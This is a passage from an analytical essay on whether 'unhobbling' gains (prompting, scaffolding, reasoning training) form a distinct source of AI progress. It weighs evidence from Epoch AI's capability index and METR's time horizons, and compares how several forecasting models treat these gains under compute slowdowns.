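Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of eight curves did not have this restriction, and its separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models showed both a jump and a steeper slope on three of the four measures. But several curves that steepen continuously did almost as well. Six of the eight curves could not represent a slowdown, so the test was much better at detecting acceleration than at detecting a stock that was running out.

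Epoch AI repeated the comparison with data up to 1 September 2026. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year and non-reasoning models gained 6. When o1-preview came out, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points higher, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. If that jump had been the whole gain, the best model in June 2026 would have scored about 148, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.

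That rules out a stock that developers used up all at once, but not one they are using up gradually. The rate of progress hardly changed within the reasoning era: the best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. If the extra progress had been fading at the rate in the table (k = 0.5), the best score in June 2026 would have been about 160, which is within the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 (159.3 to 165.8). By September it would have been about 162, but Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167. That is a rise of about 16 points a year from GPT-5, so there is no sign yet of fading at that speed. A stock that took a decade to use up would still fit the data.

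A slowdown would also take time to detect. If progress fell back to 6 points a year immediately after GPT-6 Astra, the best score would stay inside Epoch AI's prediction interval until about June 2027.

### What the old trend was

The comparison also depends on the old rate of 6 points a year, which averages two very different years. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, the next non-reasoning model to set a record, scored 126.5 almost a year later. Over the following year, the best non-reasoning score rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. The contrast may be partly accidental, because GPT-4 was far ahead of its rivals at release and its score is uncertain by several points. But if non-reasoning models were already gaining 11 points a year, reasoning training added much less to the annual gain than a comparison of 14 with 6 suggests.

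The break may have come before o1 because progress really did speed up in early 2024 for other reasons, or its early date may come from the method. The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, if extended backwards, cross in about February 2024. A method that forces the lines to meet would therefore tend to place the break months before the first reasoning model, even if nothing had happened at that time. Real accelerations may also be more gradual than a single break, according to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

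The size of the change is also hard to explain with the refilling model. If the 6 points a year came only from better base models, reaching 14 points would require each OOM of base-model progress to reveal about 1.2 OOMs of new unhobbling, which is four times the value in the table and more than the base models contribute themselves. If the old rate were 11 points a year, each OOM would need to reveal only about 0.3 OOMs.

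The data also can't give an exact speed-up in ability, because the size of a bend depends on the index's scale. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The index's intervals similarly depend on how its designers modelled the scores, so a bend could be larger or smaller on another reasonable scale.

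### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizons have a natural unit, the minutes or hours a skilled person needs for a task. They grew faster after 2024, but how much faster depends on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI fitted two lines to earlier data and found a smaller acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024. METR later corrected a modelling error, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the 89-day rate.

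Estimates for the best models are very uncertain. Epoch AI's copy of the data gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225. The top of the interval is about 11 times the bottom. That gap equals about ten months of progress if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or almost two years if it doubles every 196 days. A single model's estimate therefore can't show whether the trend has changed.

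The uncertainty comes mainly from a shortage of long tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, and that the best models could do most of even the expanded set. According to the critical forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, 82 of the 228 tasks take people less than four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98% of these, which gives almost no information about the task length at which it starts to fail half the time.

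A METR employee who replied to the post agreed that this model's horizon was beyond what the tasks could measure accurately. He disputed the criticism of the wide intervals, arguing that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. That choice is the same for every model, so he considered differences between models more reliable than the intervals suggest. He also said that long tasks are hard to make, and not only because they are expensive. METR and Epoch AI built a task set called MirrorCode, but models had partly saturated it before it was finished.

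This ceiling makes it hard to choose between the three models. The time horizon would level off if a fixed stock were running out, but it would also appear to level off if AI systems kept improving and the test had no tasks long enough to show it. METR's chart therefore can't show whether unhobbling is ending until the test includes many more tasks that take people several days.

### What else grew in the same years

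Even a perfect measure of ability would leave the cause of a steeper slope uncertain. Developers were rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning and spending far more on expert data. By late 2025 they also had AI systems that could do part of the research. Each would make the slope steeper, and one curve can't show how much each contributed. For example, unhobbling could account for all of an extra 8 points a year, or for only 2, with the three other causes adding 2 each.

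Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, suggests that the acceleration is temporary because developers were scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point. On a chart, the resulting gains would look like a steady flow until the scale-up ended. This explanation also fits Ord's expectation that progress will slow from 2027, as reinforcement learning runs out of room to grow.

Popst also argues that AI assistance can't have started the acceleration, because the index sped up at least 18 months before coding tools gave researchers real help. That seems right about the 2024 acceleration, but AI assistance could still have kept the slope steep afterwards. If AI assistance accounts for most of the doubling in progress that METR found at Anthropic, a roughly constant slope on the index could mean that other sources of progress, perhaps including unhobbling, were fading. It could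 also mean that the gains had not yet reached released models, or that one company's progress is a poor guide to the best score in the industry.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

The three models predict different patterns of gains, so researchers could separate them by testing old and new base models with old and new unhobblings. They would take base models from, say, each year from 2023 to 2026, and collect the best prompts, tools, scaffolds and post-training methods known at the end of each year. They would then apply each year's toolkit to every base model and measure the gain over the plain model in OOMs of training compute.

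| | Extra gain from each newer toolkit on the same old base model | Gain from the same toolkit on a newer base model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed stock | Shrinks towards zero | Stays the same |
| Steady flow | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Refilling stock | Shrinks towards zero | Grows |

For the comparison to be fair, every combination would need the same number of tokens per task and the same reinforcement learning compute as a share of pre-training. The researchers would also have to choose tasks that the plain models can partly do, because otherwise the gain in training compute is undefined, and keep text written by newer models out of the toolkits. If a 2026 model's worked solutions improved a 2023 model, the gain would come from the newer model's ability rather than from removing a handicap.

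METR's 2024 test of GPT-4 covers part of one row of this grid. Outside researchers could fill in more of it with open models, whose developers often publish the base version. The largest base models matter most for deciding whether the stock refills, but they are the hardest to include because companies rarely release them. A laboratory could run the whole experiment on its own models and publish the gains without revealing the models or the methods.

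## Whether a separate category improves forecasts

No one has run an experiment to test whether treating unhobbling as a separate category improves forecasts, so forecasters have had to choose an approach without that evidence. A few have estimated its size separately. Others count it as part of software progress, or extend a trend in results that already includes it, such as METR's time horizon. These approaches give the same forecast if every source of progress keeps growing at its past rate, but different forecasts if a source slows down or if the forecast concerns a single model that stays the same while people learn to use it better.

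### One attempt at a yearly rate

In March 2024, three months before Aschenbrenner's essays, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to turn the survey by Davidson and colleagues into a yearly rate of gains. They published the attempt, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, on the Alignment Forum as part of work for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses risks from AI. SaferAI wanted to know how dangerous a model could become after its developer released it or a thief stole it. The base model stays the same in that situation, so the forecast covers only better ways of using and fine-tuning it, not bigger training runs or better pre-training methods.

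Lifland and colleagues took 19 techniques that appeared between May 2020 and October 2023 and combined their compute-equivalent gains in three steps:

1. They adjusted each gain to an imaginary "average task". WebGPT's browser seemed to be worth about 20 times the training compute on answering questions but less on other tasks, so they counted it as 20 × 2/5 = 8.
2. They combined techniques of the same type, guessing how much each one added to the others. They rated Toolformer at 7 but thought it overlapped with earlier tools. They therefore multiplied the running total for tools, which stood at 9, by 7^0.3 (about 1.8), which gave 16.
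3. They combined the five types, counting the largest in full and discounting each of the others more heavily than the one before. The discount is a "composability constant" of 0.6, which they apply once to the second-largest type, twice to the third, and so on.

The totals in their table for October 2023 give the following sum:

| Type of technique | Combined gain | In OOMs | Weight | Contribution in OOMs |
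|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better data | 169 | 2.23 | 1 | 2.23 |
| Choosing a solution | 161 | 2.21 | 0.6 | 1.32 |
| Prompting | 45 | 1.65 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Scaffolding | 44 | 1.64 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Tools | 16 | 1.20 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| All five | | 8.9 | | 4.7 |

Without the discounts, the gains would multiply to nearly a billion. With them, the total is 4.7 OOMs, or about 45,000 times. Lifland and colleagues fitted a line to the totals over time and found a rise of about 1 OOM a year, twice Aschenbrenner's rate for compute. The result depends heavily on the constant, rising from 0.6 OOMs a year at a value of 0.3 to 1.6 at 0.8.

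Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the number too seriously, with good reason. The constant is a guess, based partly on a few spot checks. In one, on HotpotQA, the tree-search scaffold LATS had a gain of about 400, the simpler ReAct scaffold about 4, and the two together about 1,850. That is slightly more than the product of the separate gains, so the techniques did not overlap, but it is only one benchmark. The table also contains a slip, because the total for better data jumps from 30 to 134 at a technique that they say adds nothing to the others. If it had stayed at 30, the overall total would be about 4.3 OOMs. Two of the techniques cost 160 and 200 times as much to run as a plain model, above the limit of 100 that they had set.

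The size of the total is a bigger problem. By Aschenbrenner's count, GPT-4 used 3.5 to 4 OOMs more training compute than GPT-2. If enhancements were worth 4.7 OOMs on a typical task for any model, they could have lifted GPT-2 past GPT-4. Lifland and colleagues say this would be practically impossible in competitive programming. The total has no single value because the gains depend on the size of the model. Larger models don't always gain more, however. Lifland and colleagues also cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 gained less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 did.

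They concluded that the existing data could not support a forecast and that researchers should run experiments on combinations of techniques. They also tentatively recommended that later work forecast raw performance instead of compute-equivalent gains, especially over long periods.

### Folding it into software

Lifland followed that advice in his later work. In May 2025 he wrote *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a set of notes to update the forecasts behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. He lists the earlier result, about 10 times a year, as one piece of evidence about software, and advises taking it "very lightly". He settled on a single rate of about 6.3 times a year (0.8 OOMs) for all software progress, alongside 4.5 times a year (0.65 OOMs) for compute. To get the software rate, he started from about 4 times a year and raised it by a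 third on the logarithmic scale to allow for algorithms that become more valuable with scale. He uses unhobbling only as a reason to suspect that some of the other estimates are too low.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues, safety researchers at Google DeepMind, also leave unhobbling out of their list of causes of AI progress. They argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that compute, data and algorithmic efficiency have driven progress and could plausibly keep growing at their historical rates until 2030. They mention tool use and scaffolding only as part of the "current paradigm", and they treat test-time compute as a form of scaling. Their evidence on test-time compute includes Jones's experiments with Hex, which Aschenbrenner used to estimate the value of an unhobbling.

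Shah and colleagues' rate for algorithmic efficiency, a doubling every eight months, comes from the Epoch AI study that measured loss, so it leaves out nearly all gains from unhobbling. If those gains are large, their projection of the inputs is too low. This barely affects their conclusion, which is only that progress will continue to be meaningful. It matters more for their assumption that general capabilities will not make large jumps while inputs such as compute and research effort increase gradually. Unhobblings are the most likely exception, because a change that requires few resources can have a large effect. In ARC-AGI-3, better memory handling raised GPT-6 Astra's best score by 37 points. One set of puzzle games is weak evidence about general capability, but anyone who relies on the assumption has a reason to track unhobbling separately.

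Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 survey, uses the widest definition of software in a later study with Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. The definition includes algorithms, data, fine-tuning, scaffolding and "inference-time techniques like o1". Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of recent progress, and simulate how fast it would improve if AI systems took over AI research while compute stayed constant. If much of the gain from o1 and its successors required extra compute, as Ord argues, some of the progress they attribute to software could not continue with constant compute. A separate estimate for each technique would show how much.

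### Extending a trend in results

*AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027, starts from a measured result, METR's time horizon. It extends the horizon to the point where AI could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, a milestone called the Automated Coder. The forecast then allows for changes in the growth of compute and human labour, for the help AI gives to researchers, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon becomes easier than the last.

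None of these factors is unhobbling. The project measures effective compute by what models can do, so any technique that lengthens the time horizon, whether a new architecture or a scaffold, counts as better software. Data has no separate term either, because the forecast assumes it improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland, one of the forecasters, thinks modelling data properly would push the date back a little.

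The project also considers trends in revenue and in coding uplift, meaning how much faster programmers work with AI. If the revenue of the leading AI companies, about $20 billion a year, kept growing 4.1-fold annually, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, gives this method some weight. He would prefer to extend the trend in coding uplift, but no one has measured it regularly enough.

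A forecast that starts from results avoids having to add up separate gains, but the cause of a trend matters again when its slope changes. Kokotajlo calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in 2034 if growth stayed exponential at the long-run rate, and in 2030 at the faster rate seen since 2024, a doubling about every four months. To choose between these rates, he had to ask why progress had sped up. Much like Popst, he attributed this to a temporary scale-up of reinforcement learning, so he expected growth to fall back towards the old rate. That is a judgement about the main unhobbling of the period, which no term in the model represents.

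### What happens when compute slows

Joel Becker, who worked on the 2024 estimate with Lifland, has since helped to write a forecast in which all progress depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve only through experiments that themselves use compute. They also assume that companies split their research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. Over time this gives:

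growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

γ is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, λ is how much running more experiments speeds up algorithmic progress, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The 1 in the brackets represents training compute, and λ/β represents algorithmic progress from experiments. Since 2019 both the time horizon and compute have grown at steady rates, so Whitfill and colleagues treat the multiplier as constant. With a constant multiplier, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon.

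They tested part of this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models whose developers used nearly the same methods at several sizes. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, and 95% after they corrected for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. The line flattened slightly at the top, and they don't consider the evidence decisive. It also can't show whether gains from unhobbling depend on compute, because the methods hardly varied within each family.

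One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. It puts the 50% time horizon at one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon comes seven years later than the simple trend suggests. An appendix adds human researchers as a second input to algorithmic progress. In that version, progress slows by less than half if companies keep hiring while compute growth falls. Unhobbling is a likely example of progress driven by researchers, because one person can write a good scaffold without a large cluster of chips.

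For example, two forecasters might agree that in recent years compute added 0.5 OOMs a year, algorithmic efficiency 0.5 and unhobbling 0.3. They might also agree that the growth of compute is about to halve while efficiency keeps growing at the same rate. But they disagree about whether unhobbling is independent of compute or proportional to it, so their forecasts differ.

| OOMs of effective compute | Past trend | Unhobbling independent of compute | Unhobbling proportional to compute |
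|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, per year | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, per year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unhobbling, per year | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Total, per year | 1.3 | 1.05 | 0.9 |
| Total over four years | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

After four years the forecasts are 0.6 OOMs apart, a factor of four in effective compute. The more pessimistic forecaster expects to reach 4.2 OOMs eight months later than the other, which is a modest delay. The gap is also smaller than the 1.0 OOM that both forecasters lose from the slowdown in compute. The gap equals the yearly rate of unhobbling, times the fraction by which compute growth falls, times the number of years (0.3 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.6). It is zero if compute growth doesn't change, and doubles to 1.2 OOMs if compute growth stops.

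The gap also grows with the estimated rate. At the 1 OOM a year that Lifland and colleagues found in 2024, it would be 2 OOMs, a factor of 100. But how a forecast treats algorithmic efficiency can matter more than how it treats unhobbling. If efficiency were also proportional to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the yearly total would fall to 0.65 OOMs and the four-year total to 2.6. A forecaster who uses one rate for all software has to choose between 4.2 and 2.6 OOMs, while one who uses separate terms can decide how much compute each part needs and reach 3.6 or any other total in between.

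Unhobbling as a whole depends partly on compute growth. A compute slowdown would barely affect work on prompts and scaffolds, but it would slow further gains from reasoning training.

### How the forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner's compute forecast is roughly on course, as far as anyone outside the laboratories can tell. He predicted 2 to 3 OOMs more than GPT-4 by the end of 2027, which would be 2 × 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, based on a common estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Published estimates for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, are about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 25 times GPT-4, or 1.4 OOMs. His rate of 0.5 OOMs a year gives 1.2 OOMs for the 28 months between the two releases. Another fourfold increase would reach the low end of his range.

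Grok 4 was unusually large, though. If GPT-5 used a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, as Ho's comparison implies, it was only about 0.7 OOMs above GPT-4. In his May 2025 notes, Lifland wrote that xAI was on trend but that other companies did not seem to have released anything much larger than GPT-4. The leading laboratories have not published compute figures for their 2026 models, so outsiders can't check whether the trend has continued.

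Reinforcement learning used about half of Grok 4's compute, so the model's pre-training used only about 1.1 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-4. A forecaster who adds reasoning training separately, as unhobbling, should use this lower figure, not the total, to avoid counting that training twice.

Capabilities kept improving in the year before Ho's February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, although training compute hardly grew. That supports Aschenbrenner's broader point that compute explains only part of AI progress. But Ho thinks better data is a more plausible explanation than algorithms that improve with scale, and he doesn't single out unhobbling. His data category includes reinforcement learning environments, which would fall under further post-training on Aschenbrenner's list of unhobbling gains. The same improvement can therefore be evidence for or against a separate category,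 depending on how unhobbling is defined.

The AI Futures Project has judged its own earlier work quite harshly. The version of the AI 2027 forecast based on time horizons had a central date of January 2027 for a "superhuman coder", a stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. In December 2025 the new model gave December 2031 for the same milestone. The project traced the five-year difference to four changes:

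- About two years came from a smaller boost from AI to research before full automation. The old version had ignored diminishing returns and contained an error that exaggerated the boost.
- About one year came from new estimates of how time horizons grow.
- About one year came from lower forecasts of compute and staff.
- About one year came from counting the compute needed for experiments.

Unhobbling is not on the list. Lifland distrusted the old result at the time and personally put the date at 2030, which he later said looked "more right". The project says improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence about AI did. Even a perfect estimate of unhobbling would have corrected little of this error.

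In early 2026, AI Futures Project brought Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, after METR revised its time horizons and new models arrived. The previous December, he had thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no sign of one by September 2026, although more than a year of that period remained. He had also said he would shorten his timelines if revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and lengthen them if it grew twofold or less. OpenAI's revenue had reached about three and a half times its 2025 level by late September, if Axios's figure is right.

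Forecasts of slower progress have often moved earlier too. According to Shah and colleagues, AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The AI Futures Project notes that the 2023 answer was 2116 when the question was about automating every occupation. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for transformative AI had a median of about 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later. Davidson's 2023 model gave about 2040. With updated figures it now gives dates from the late 2020s to the early 2030s, because compute and algorithms both grew faster than he had assumed. These revisions don't show that leaving out unhobbling caused the errors, since "algorithms" in such updates may or may not include it.

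Some forecasters still expect slower progress. Lifland's range is very wide, with a 10% chance that the Automated Coder arrives after 2085. Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic effects to take decades however quickly models improve, and a separate term for unhobbling would not change their forecast. Whitfill and colleagues expect a delay because of compute.

### What would count as evidence

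A slowdown in compute would be the best natural test. Suppose time horizons double every 89 days, as METR found for the period since 2024, and keep pace with effective compute. In the two-forecaster example, halving compute growth would lengthen the doubling time to about 110 days if unhobbling is independent of compute, and to about 129 days if unhobbling slows in proportion to compute. If efficiency gains also slow in proportion, the doubling time would be 178 days. METR could probably distinguish 110 days from 178 after a few years, but 110 and 129 are too close to distinguish with its present margins of error.

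Even a clear result of 110 days would not by itself establish a separate source of progress, because faster improvement in data or algorithms would look the same. The experiment with yearly toolkits would help settle this. Steady gains on an old base model at a fixed running cost would support a separate term, while gains that faded quickly or needed many more tokens would be evidence against one.

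A separate term also has to be accurate enough to improve the forecast. Lifland and colleagues' range of 0.6 to 1.6 OOMs a year gives 2.4 to 6.4 OOMs over four years. That spread of 4 OOMs is twice the contribution Aschenbrenner expected from compute. Adding a term that uncertain to a general forecast could easily make it less accurate than extending METR's trend. Forecasters could test this by publishing forecasts with and without the term and comparing their errors once the results are in.

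For a model whose parameters are already public or stolen, a rough estimate of unhobbling is better than none, provided evaluators measure it on that model. Davidson and colleagues' safety buffer depends on how much such a model can still improve, and forecasts of the best new models don't provide that figure.
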